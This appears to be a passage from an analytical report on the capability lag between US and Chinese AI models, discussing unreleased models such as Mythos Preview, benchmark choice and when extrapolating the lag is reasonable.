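Counting unreleased models can widen the measured US lead. Anthropic's employees got access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, when the best released US model was GPT-5.3 Codex. If Mythos Preview is counted, using scaling01's estimate of 161, the US lead over the best Chinese model on that day was about 13 points instead of eight.

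The lag in months can change much less than the gap in points. If Mythos Preview counts from February 24, it becomes the first US model better than Kimi K3, nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro, and K3's lag rises from 4.4 to 4.7 months. A secret model far above the Chinese level widens the gap in points but has little effect on the date when US companies passed that level.

In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum discussion from spring 2026, one comment puts the gap at less than two months because Kimi K2.6 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's index. Another puts it at about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos, an unreleased model, in February. The choice of index matters more here than whether Mythos is counted. On the ECI, K2.6 scored four points below Opus 4.6 and was already five to six months behind released US models.

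Unreleased models are a bigger problem for forecasts. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that K3 looked close only because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished successors. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were both out by September, and the frontier moved sharply ahead. No one could have calculated the size of that jump from the models that were public in July. If companies stop releasing their best models, rivals can't distill them, so the real lag could grow even as the lag between public models shrinks.

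### When is it reasonable to extrapolate a lag?

Results from 2026 support using the average lag to predict when Chinese models will reach a broad level of ability that US models have already reached. A forecast of five to eight months would have covered every match in the first table except the one for o3. This method works best a few months ahead, while each side's access to computing and training data is still roughly what it was when the lag was measured.

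The measured lag works less well for predicting a single skill. On the same day, Kimi K3 led in front-end code and was far behind on ExploitBench, so a forecast about cyberattacks needs a lag measured on cyberattacks, preferably on long tasks as well as short ones.

How quickly Chinese developers catch up also depends on the kind of advance. They took 14 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with about 16 times as much computing as the largest Chinese models of early 2024. They took only about four months to pass o1-preview, which relied on a method that took little computing to copy. If the next US gains come mainly from much larger models, the GPT-4 precedent is more relevant, especially with tighter limits on chips. If they come from better training methods, Chinese companies may again catch up in less than seven months, even with their current computing.
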